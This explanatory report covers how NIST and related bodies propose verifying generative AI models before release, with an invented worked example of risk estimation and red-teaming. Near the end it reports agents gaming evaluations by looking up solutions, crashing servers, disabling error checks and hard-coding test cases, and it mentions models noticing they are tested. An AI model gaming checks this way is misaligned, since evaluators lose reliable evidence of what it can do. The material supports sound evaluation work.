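# Pre-release verification of generative AI models: what government standards bodies propose and how it differs from companies' own testing

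## What does it mean to verify a generative AI model before release?

Pre-release verification of a generative AI model means checking it before anyone outside the company can use it. The checks cover what the model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards against harm work. A generative AI model produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to a request. Most of the models that concern governments are large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, and agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run programs, browse the web and carry out long tasks.

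A company can release a model by selling access over the internet, opening it to a few selected partners, or publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. This choice affects how much must be right beforehand. If a problem turns up later, the company can patch or withdraw an online service. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the US government's body for testing such models, warned in its draft guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that companies mostly can't do this with published weights.

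### Measurement, verification and validation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement science, calls all this checking TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. People who work on AI often use the four words interchangeably. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes them, drawing mostly on the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

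Evaluation means determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one kind of evaluation. It uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure something, such as how many questions from a fixed set a model answers correctly. Interviewing users can be part of an evaluation, but it isn't testing in this sense. Verification and validation are also kinds of evaluation. Verification establishes that a product meets the requirements its makers were building to, and validation establishes that it meets the needs of a specific intended use.

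Suppose a company runs a new model on a cybersecurity benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model solves 62% of them. This result is a measurement, but the company can't say whether the model passed because nobody has defined what counts as passing.

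Now suppose the company had committed beforehand to hold back any model that solves at least half of those tasks, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts. With a score of 62%, the model would fail that requirement. A second person can check the claim that a model is below the agreed cyber threshold, but can't check the claim that it is safe until someone specifies what would make that claim false.

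This also means that verification is only as good as the requirement behind it. A company that sets its limit at 90% will verify more models than one that sets it at 50%, even if the models are the same. To validate a system, the evaluator also has to know who will use it and for what. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes can validate it for that purpose, but the developer can't, because it may not know about that use.

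These definitions are provisional. NIST was still asking the public to comment on what the four terms should mean when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing assessments, in August 2026.

### What testers look at

Some tests measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in real software or help a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. Testers adjust the prompts, the tools and sometimes the training to bring out the model's best performance, because a poor score may only reflect a poor effort by the tester. This process is called capability elicitation. Testers can measure ability with benchmarks or with uplift studies, which cost more but are closer to real life. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without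 it, and researchers compare the results.

A model's tendencies are distinct from its capabilities. A model that is able to deceive its user may rarely do so, while a less capable model may do it regularly. To measure tendencies, testers give a model tasks that offer a shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut. For example, an agent asked to make a faulty program pass its tests can either fix the program or rewrite the tests. The measured rate applies to the conditions of the test and may differ under others.

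Verification also covers safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts for misuse and limiting who gets access. A model can have both a dangerous ability and good safeguards, so a test that finds the ability doesn't contradict a test that finds the safeguards work. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute said that safeguards were often brittle and that models trained to decline harmful requests would often comply once an adversary reworded the request or added text to it.

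Red-teaming is the usual way to find such weaknesses. The institute defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, most often by dedicated teams that adopt an adversary's methods. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, whereas a red team changes its approach after each failed attempt, as a real attacker would. Red-teaming is therefore better at discovering unexpected problems but worse at comparing models. NIST complained that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses of the term, both within AI and in other fields. A developer's statement that it "red-teamed" a model is therefore of little use unless the developer also specifies who attacked what, with what access and for how long.

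An audit of the company's process may not involve using the model at all. The auditor reads risk assessments, test records and minutes of decisions to check whether the company ran the tests it described and whether a bad result could have changed the release. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers this kind of process. Such an audit doesn't establish how a model behaves, because a company can meet a management standard even if one of its models does badly on every test above, and poor records don't rule out a well-behaved model.

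### Why generative models are hard to verify

A laboratory can check whether an electric kettle meets its specification, such as holding a given number of litres, switching off when the water boils and protecting users from electric shock. The next kettle off the production line will behave like the one tested. Generative models differ from this pattern in at least three ways.

Generative AI models have no complete specification. Developers train a model rather than write out its behaviour line by line, and they can't fully predict which abilities it will gain. The amount of data and computing power used in training gives a rough indication, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute regarded its relationship to a model's capabilities and misuse risks as uncertain. Testing is therefore partly a way to discover what the model can do. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets its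 specification, a technique called formal verification, but NIST considers this generally out of reach for large models. It also warns that some objectives are too vague to turn into testable criteria.

The range of uses is also open-ended. The same model may write poems, debug banking software and answer medical questions, and other companies will build it into products that its developer never considered. As a result, the developer understands the model and the customer understands the use, but neither understands both. Whether a model causes harm also depends on factors outside it. For example, building a weapon takes a series of tasks. The model may help with only some of them, and controls on materials may matter more than anything the model writes.

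Output varies too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Say a model succeeds at some hacking task in one attempt out of five. A user who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

if the attempts are independent. Is the model's success rate 20% or 89%? Both figures are correct, and a requirement that leaves out the number of attempts can't settle which of them counts.

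Engineers normally check a complicated machine by testing its parts separately. NIST notes that this works poorly for generative AI models, because a model doesn't divide into parts that can be tested this way and because it interacts with the systems around it in ways that are hard to foresee. Results also go out of date as a system or its surroundings change. NIST advises expecting findings about likelihoods and making sure that whoever receives them understands they are not certainties.

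### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, developers test their own models. They have the earliest access and know most about how the model was built, but they also want to sell it. Government testers can use classified knowledge, for example about biological weapons, that a company may be unable to obtain. Third-party testers are organisations outside both the developer and the government that test a model or audit the developer's claims about it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute saw their role as complementing the developer's work and helping to hold developers accountable. But an outside tester, however independent, generally sees only what the developer agrees to show.

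NIST, the oldest of the public bodies, is part of the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate companies. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, its work in this area goes back to tests of automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, and it has since run hundreds of evaluations. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, through voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

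The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests frontier models and has no power to license them. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards and do not test models. They develop their AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42.

This arrangement took shape quickly. In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. In October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government and directed the Commerce Department to establish guidelines for red-teaming. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within days of each other that autumn, and a year later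 the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI, which Carvao (2025) interpreted as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

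The American centre's name has since changed again. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although much of its published work carries the older name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI evaluation" on a government website is an AI evaluation. More seriously, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. The centre has since resumed some publication, and on 24 November it released a draft on uplift studies for public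 comment.

### Licences, laws, standards and guidelines

The consequences of a failed test depend on the kind of rule that requires it. A licence is permission a company needs before it acts. For example, an American drug maker can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however good the company believes its own trials to be. Other laws impose duties, such as testing and keeping records, but let the company release its product without approval. The company risks a penalty if it turns out not to have complied. The European Union's AI Act places duties of this sort on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

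A consensus standard is a text that companies, researchers, governments and other interested parties agree on within a standards organisation. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. NIST wants its TEVV text to become a consensus standard. It plans to submit a "zero draft", a preliminary version written with public input, to INCITS/AI, the private sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If the committee proposes the draft and SC 42 takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any typical contributor. The finished standard would not specify which cyber benchmark a developer should run or what score is too high. NIST proposes only a general framework because it considers the field to be moving too fast for detailed prescriptions.

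NIST's guidance for AI developers is voluntary, so a company can adopt only part of it, or none, without breaking any law. But if the company publicly commits to a specific practice in the guidance, outsiders can check its conduct against that commitment.

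## What does NIST tell developers to do before they release a model?

NIST has written two sets of advice on what to do before releasing a model. The first covers risks ranging from privacy to nuclear weapons and applies to any organisation that builds or uses generative AI. The second covers only deliberate misuse of powerful models, and gives much more detail on what a developer should test, record and decide before release.

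### The Generative AI Profile

The broader text is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered AI 600-1. It accompanies a similarly named general framework from January 2023, which divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the risks), measure (test for them) and manage (act on the results). The profile applies these functions to 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

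| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to the knowledge needed for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements presented with confidence, often called hallucinations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and inferences about people from scattered facts |
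| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Too much or too little trust in a system, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the AI systems themselves |
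| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults who didn't consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody vetted properly |

NIST included only risks with evidence as of mid-2024 and left out more speculative risks from future systems. It cited research finding that language models gave little more help with biological weapons than a search engine did. That finding applied to the models of the time, and NIST recommended continued monitoring.

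Testing before release can reveal some of these risks much better than others. A developer can count how often a model invents a legal citation, but can't easily predict whether millions of users will gradually stop trusting genuine photographs. NIST acknowledges that long-term social and political effects are hard to estimate with current methods.

A public working group helped NIST write the profile. The group focused on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), and most of the suggested actions address one of these four areas.

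NIST wrote that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. One of its examples is giving models exams written for humans. A model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession. Another example is jailbreak testing, which uses deliberately crafted prompts to try to get around a model's restrictions. These tests can find a hole in the safeguards without establishing how reliable the model is in ordinary use.

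Benchmark results can be unreliable because small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter them, some widely used test sets contain wrong answers, and a model may have seen the questions during training. NIST also wants developers to show that a metric measures the intended concept. A score for "hateful content", for example, depends on what the graders consider hateful.

The profile's main remedy is to involve more people. Developers can run focus groups and surveys early on and field tests later, in which people use the system under realistic conditions. With enough participants, developers can use field tests to estimate how often a harm will occur, which they can't do with red teaming because red teamers are trying to cause failures.

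For red-teaming itself, NIST describes four arrangements:

- Members of the general public probe the model, which works better with large groups.
- Specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity do so.
- The two work together, for instance with experts checking or rewriting the public's prompts.
- An AI model works alongside human testers. This can cost less than using humans alone, and AI and human testers may be suited to finding different harms.

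NIST suggests that the people who run red-teaming exercises not be directly involved in developing the model being tested. It also suggests that developers document the instructions they give red-teamers and analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

The profile's actions on release decisions are scattered through its long tables, but together they form a procedure. A company should set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and check them as part of a "go/no-go" approval. Before developing a highly capable model, it should have a plan for testing whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a policy for responding to the results. It should also have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk proves unacceptable.

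NIST says test results should reach the people with authority to approve the release. Otherwise, they could approve a launch without knowing about a serious problem the testers found. The company should also verify and document that it considered the results of red-teaming and other outside feedback in its decision. If a risk is within the company's tolerance, the company should record the trade-offs it made and consider releasing the model in stages.

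NIST does not set the thresholds. An auditor could use the profile to check that a company had set a threshold, that the right people saw the results and that it had a plan for halting, but would need some other basis for judging whether the threshold was sensible.

### Guidelines on deliberate misuse

The narrower text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a draft by the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute published the first version in July 2024 and an expanded second version in January 2025.

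In the guidelines, a dual-use foundation model is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model with good safeguards still counts. The guidelines cover misuse such as weapons development, cyberattacks and the production of sexual abuse images. They don't cover accidents. They also don't cover small specialised models, although the institute notes that people can misuse these too.

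The institute sets seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, such as theft of its weights, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of a planned deployment.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor the model for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

Each objective has suggested practices, and each practice has a list of documents that could show whether the company followed it. A company may use a different practice and can record why it works at least as well. Without these documents, an outsider trying to verify the work has only the company's word that it was done. But the institute allows companies to withhold sensitive details or share them only with national security authorities.

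### From threat profile to release decision

Suppose a company is about to train Wren, a language model it plans to sell as a coding assistant. Wren and all figures about it are invented.

#### Threat profiles

The process starts before training, when the company looks at models already in use that should have similar abilities to the new one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls these proxy models. Models with many users are the most informative, since there may be evidence of how people have misused them. The company chooses its own previous model and a competitor's. Criminals have used both to write malicious code, so the company expects them to try the same with Wren.

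It then writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task and what harm would result. One profile for Wren describes a criminal gang with little technical skill that breaks into the networks of small firms and demands a ransom. The gang has to choose a target, find a flaw in its software, write a program that exploits the flaw, spread through the network, lock the files and collect the money. Wren could help a lot with finding and exploiting the flaw, but hardly at all with collecting the money.

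The same ability can require several profiles. A foreign intelligence service might also use Wren to find software flaws, but it has more skill and different aims, so the company profiles it separately. For chemical and biological risks, the institute distinguishes among an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It says government agencies can supply such profiles. Detailed profiles in this field are mainly necessary when a model may give malicious actors abilities they couldn't get before. Otherwise, comparing the model with proxy models is usually enough.

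The company should record its list of profiles, how it chose them, why it believes they cover the important cases and how it will update them.

#### Marginal risk

For each profile, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The institute is interested in marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Say that gangs of this kind already carry out 40 successful attacks a year, at an average cost to the victims of $2 million. The company forecasts that Wren without safeguards would raise this to 50. The marginal risk is then

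(50 − 40) × $2 million = $20 million a year.

The $80 million of damage from the original 40 attacks is not attributed to Wren, because it would happen without Wren. Without such a baseline, a developer would have to treat a model as dangerous for repeating information found in any library. The institute also wants the estimate to account for obstacles outside the model, such as controls on physical materials and society's ability to defend itself.

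Marginal risk can understate the combined effect of several releases because the baseline moves with each one. If four companies in turn each release a model that adds $9 million of annual damage to what was possible before, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of $9 million, even though the total has risen by $36 million. NIST recommends updating estimates when the wider environment becomes more or less vulnerable, but this doesn't make any one company responsible for the total.

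As evidence for this step, the guidelines call for a written risk assessment for each threat profile. Where possible, the company should also compare its past predictions for proxy models with what happened. This comparison is one of the more useful requests in the guidelines because it would show whether a company's forecasts are consistently too low.

#### Capability evaluation

The company then tests what Wren can do during training, after training, and again when it is part of a product. The institute suggests starting with cheap, automated tests, because they can sometimes rule out a danger. If a model can't find an obvious flaw in a few lines of code, it is unlikely to find a subtle one in a large program. But a model that does find the obvious flaw might still be useless to a real attacker, so the company needs a harder test to find out.

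Wren finds the planted flaws in 43 of 50 short programs, so the company moves on to an uplift study. It recruits 60 amateur programmers and asks them to break into a practice network. Of the 30 who have Wren's help, with its safeguards switched off, 12 succeed, compared with 5 of the 30 who work without it. Based on these results, the company's experts raise their forecast from 10 extra attacks a year to 15, or $30 million.

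This is the least reliable step in the calculation. No formula converts the difference between 5 and 12 successes into a number of real attacks, and with groups this small, part of that difference could be due to chance. The institute warns that test results may not carry over to the real world and recommends comparing them with what is known about proxy models.

The company should also put real effort into eliciting Wren's capabilities, so that the test scores reflect its best performance. If criminals could put more effort into this than the testers did, the company should allow for the difference when it interprets the results. It should check, too, whether any of the test questions were in Wren's training data.

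Here the institute asks for a good deal of documentation:

- the tasks used for each threat profile, the results and a representative sample of the test data
- a description of each method that is detailed enough for someone else to repeat it
- an analysis of how the tasks relate to the misuse the company is worried about, including the uncertainties

#### Red-teaming the safeguards

The company now trains Wren to refuse requests for attack code and adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations. It needs to know whether a determined person could get past these safeguards.

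The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the red team a defined goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. Red team members should have the relevant skills, be independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail. They should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving its terms of service and any legal liability so that they can work freely. If the goal is a stand-in for the real harm, it must be at least as easy to achieve as that harm, because otherwise a failed attempt would show little about whether an attacker could cause it.

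The company hires six outside security researchers for three weeks to try to get Wren to write programs that attack 20 practice targets, and pays them a bonus for each program that works. A real gang could spend months on this, so the company tells the researchers how its filter works to make up for the shorter time. They succeed against 15 of the 20 targets with the safeguards off and 3 with them on.

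The institute also asks developers to find the lowest level of access at which a red team can reach its goal. Customers who use Wren over the internet can't remove its filter. But if the company published the weights, anyone could run Wren without the filter and might train away the refusals too, so the relevant result would be closer to 15 than to 3.

For each red-teaming exercise, the company should record the risk it addressed, the goal, the team's members and their expertise, and the resources, access and time they had. It should also summarise the results and include the red team's own interpretation of them, which could help an outsider spot a company that reports "no serious problems" when its testers thought otherwise.

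#### Residual risk and the margin of safety

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The red team's successes fell from 15 targets to 3, a fifth of the earlier number. If the company assumes that real attacks will fall in the same proportion, it would expect Wren to cause 3 extra attacks a year instead of 15, at a cost of $6 million. That is below the $10 million limit the company had set beforehand.

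The institute advises developers to consider a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk they measured before release and the actual risk after it. The actual risk may be higher because attackers have more time than testers, share their discoveries, and may combine the model with tools that didn't exist during testing. The buffer should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. In Wren's case, the company isn't very confident in its estimate, so it assumes that the true figure could be twice as high, or $12 million, which is over the limit.

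If a company can't manage the risk adequately, NIST tells it to decide whether to modify or delay the deployment. The company could add safeguards and repeat the red-team exercise, spend more time improving its estimate, or give access to fewer people. Wren's developer decides to sell the model only to businesses whose identity it has checked, and estimates that this will reduce the extra attacks to 2 a year.

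| Stage | Extra attacks a year | Estimated cost | Cost with margin of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | 10 | $20 million | – |
| After capability tests, without safeguards | 15 | $30 million | $60 million |
| With safeguards, on sale to anyone | 3 | $6 million | $12 million |
| With safeguards, on sale to vetted businesses | 2 | $4 million | $8 million |

The figure for the limited release is $8 million, so the company goes ahead with it. The limited release also lets the company see how people use Wren before offering it more widely. The institute encourages this approach as long as the early release doesn't itself pose a significant risk.

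By this point the company should have records of its safeguards, the evidence that they work, and the level of access and risk in each planned deployment. In the last document, the company explains why it judged the risk adequately managed and the deployment within its risk tolerance. The figures are still guesses, but a reader of these records could challenge specific choices, such as the factor of two for the margin or the assumption that real attacks decrease in line with the red team's success rate.

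### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The company chose the $10 million limit itself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute refers throughout to the organisation's risk tolerances, which it says may reflect legal obligations, and it sets no upper bound on them. A competitor with a $50 million limit could sell the same model to anyone and still follow the guidelines.

The institute lists an increase in expected benefits as one factor that may also change the tolerance, so a company could accept more risk from a model it expected to be more useful. This is reasonable in principle, since people accept side effects from a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept from a cough syrup. But the company weighing the benefits also profits from the release, and many of the people who might be harmed aren't its customers.

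The institute didn't directly explain why it set no limit, but it described the methods for measuring misuse risk as still developing and noted that companies may be unable to fully achieve some of the objectives with current science. A limit in dollars or deaths is hard to enforce if nobody can measure the quantity reliably. This is less of a problem for limits that describe an ability testers can observe, such as helping an amateur break into a standard practice network. Some companies have published limits of this kind for their own models.

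Much of the public comment on the first draft concerned the guidelines' scope. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the institute in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, as with chatbots. It also wanted the guidelines to address systems of several AI agents, in which misuse could spread from one agent to the next, and to include a way to report misuse after release. The second draft has a practice on reporting incidents, including to shared databases and other developers, but none of the practices under its seven objectives deals specifically with networks of agents.

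In its comments on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, recommended reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft still has seven objectives, with a diagram that matches them to stages of development. The institute points out that planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage, which makes a strict sequence difficult.

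*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, describes the changes NIST made in response to feedback from more than 70 experts. NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk, added appendices on test methods and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse, and adapted the advice for developers who publish their models' weights. It also added advice for other businesses in the supply chain, such as cloud providers. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

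The institute limited its guidance to deliberate misuse. It acknowledged that this leaves out other important risks and referred readers to existing guidance on those, including the Generative AI Profile. A developer that wants to cover both deliberate misuse and ordinary failures such as confabulation therefore needs both documents.

### Are the two documents still current?

The final Generative AI Profile replaced the April 2024 draft on 26 July 2024. The general 2023 framework it accompanies is now under revision. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment. The profile's suggested actions follow the 2023 framework's numbering, so they may need revision once the new framework is final.

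As far as the public record shows, NIST never finalized its misuse guidelines. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database, lists the responses as being processed since that date. NIST had written the draft partly to carry out Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked five days after the draft came out. The revocation ended the instruction to produce the guidelines but didn't withdraw the draft.

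NIST has since published more on measurement, including its draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A company that says it follows AI 800-1 is following a draft, and it would help if the company said which one.

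## How do standards bodies propose to make test results reliable?

In its misuse guidelines, NIST tells developers to test what a model can do, but gives them little help with choosing the questions or working out the margin of error. In January 2026, it published AI 800-2, a draft that addresses both for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs the benchmark and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that use AI and third-party testers.

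The draft groups nine practices into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and is aimed at third-party testers. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Both texts are voluntary.

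### Choosing what to measure

Before running any tests, evaluators should write down why they are testing the model and exactly what they want to measure. For example, the developer of Wren, the invented coding assistant from the previous section, wants to know whether Wren would help unskilled criminals break into the networks of small firms. The developer decides to measure how well Wren finds exploitable flaws in software.

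The network calls the ability being measured the "measurement construct". A test has construct validity if it measures that ability. A multiple-choice quiz on security terms would have poor construct validity for Wren, because a model could know every term and still be unable to find a flaw. Short programs with planted flaws would be a better test, but they leave out the difficulty of searching a large program. That could weaken the test's external validity, which is how well its results carry over to real conditions. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity. The network wants evaluators to explain their choice of tasks, state what the tasks leave out and measure separate skills separately. If Wren lost points for putting correct answers in the wrong format, its score would reflect formatting as well as hacking ability.

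Evaluators then look for a suitable benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that they should record whether it measures the ability directly or only by proxy. NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks that have checkable answers and don't change much over time. They work less well when the task is subjective or involves a person working with the model. So evaluators can use a benchmark to check whether a piece of attack code runs, but it is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot comforts a grieving user.

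A benchmark is also less informative if it is too easy or too hard. If the best models all score close to 100%, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer separate them. On a very hard benchmark, a score of 10% is difficult to interpret unless the evaluator knows how people score on the same questions. The network therefore recommends human baselines where the evaluation's purpose calls for a comparison.

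The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, applied the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers, to see whether they would steer people towards or away from certain areas because of race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), co-signed by 17 other organisations, says the highest-stakes decisions are made in this first stage. A well-run test can miss discrimination completely if nobody set out to measure it, and NFHA found that current benchmarks weren't designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that AI can produce in fields such as housing.

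The groups want NIST to recommend two checks for systems in high-stakes fields. One is for disparate treatment, where a model answers otherwise identical requests differently depending on, for example, the person's race. The other is for disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for one group even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. It is reasonable to ask this of a lender or a housing authority, which knows what its system is for. It is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't test for discrimination in every possible use.

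### Running the test

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for running a test, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring of the answers. NIST wants protocols to make results comparable between models. The network says evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria. But it adds that giving every model the same prompt may be unfair when evaluators want to know the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can work poorly for another.

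#### Capability elicitation

In capability elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation, evaluators try a prompt, read the answers, change something and try again. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, but careless elicitation can make it look stronger.

Say Wren's developer tries 30 prompts on the same questions and reports the score from the best one. Some of that prompt's advantage will be luck, and it will disappear on new questions. The network regards tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

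- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning

With 200 programs, Wren's developer might use 4 for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for the reported score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions wouldn't need to use three quarters of them for tuning.

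The evaluator should also record the settings. One is reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before it answers, which usually increases both the score and the cost. Another is whether the safeguards were on, since a model may refuse a task it can do. The company hosting the model can also affect the results, because some hosts run compressed versions or accept less text at once. For agents, the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft also covers scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), budgets for time and money, and rules for when an agent should stop.

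#### Scoring and debugging

A program can check whether a number is correct, but many answers require judgement, so evaluators often use another language model to score them. The network advises comparing a sample of the AI judge's scores with human scores. In NFHA's housing test, staff who audited the raw data found made-up answers and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that an evaluation can stop working when the developer of the judge model withdraws that model.

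Evaluators should begin with a few questions and run the full test only once everything seems to be working. A score of zero may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answer. Telling these apart requires reading the transcripts, the records of what the model received and produced. The network recommends paying particular attention to failures and odd results. If the scores differ greatly from those the developer published, the evaluator may have tested a badly configured copy. Evaluators should also report any signs that the model detected it was being tested.

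#### How often does it work?

Evaluators can ask a model the same question several times. AI 800-2 treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that repeated attempts also measure whether an agent behaves consistently, which is important in its own right.

Imagine an agent that has a 70% chance of completing a certain task on each attempt. Over five independent attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, but it will succeed all five times with probability only

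0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

The average score of 70% is a poor guide for either a criminal who needs to break in once or a bank that wants the agent to process payments. The relevant figure for the criminal is 99.8%, while the bank should care more about the 17%.

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Many agents handled technical faults well, such as a service that timed out, but failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The best current models are newer, so the gap may have changed, and a developer would have to repeat the tasks to find out.

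Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to make reliability a standard objective, especially for agents. They divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, a system's ability to predict its own failures, and safety, which includes how much harm the failures cause. An agent that sometimes returns a badly formatted table could have the same accuracy as one that sometimes deletes a customer database. The draft of AI 800-2 already mentions robustness and worst-case behaviour, so NIST could add much of this without restructuring the document.

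### Contamination and cheating

A test result can also be wrong because of contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions are in the model's training data. The model may remember them and score higher than it would on new questions. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private, but then outsiders can't easily check the questions for mistakes.

Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST examined transcripts of coding and hacking evaluations and found models looking up published solutions on the internet, which it calls solution contamination. It also found what it calls grader gaming, where models got credit by exploiting gaps in the scoring. Some models crashed a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. On coding tasks, some disabled the checks meant to catch errors or wrote code that worked only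 for the test cases.

The network recommends disconnecting the agent from the internet where access isn't essential, so that it can't look up solutions. But real attackers have internet access, so an evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could achieve with Wren may need to leave the connection on, block known solutions and search the transcripts for cheating.

NIST is also building a service, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), that keeps test data from developers so they can't train their models on it. Under the road map NIST published on 24 July 2026, an organisation with suitable unpublished data submits it along with a task, and developers who want to take part submit their models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores, with their uncertainty, on a leaderboard.

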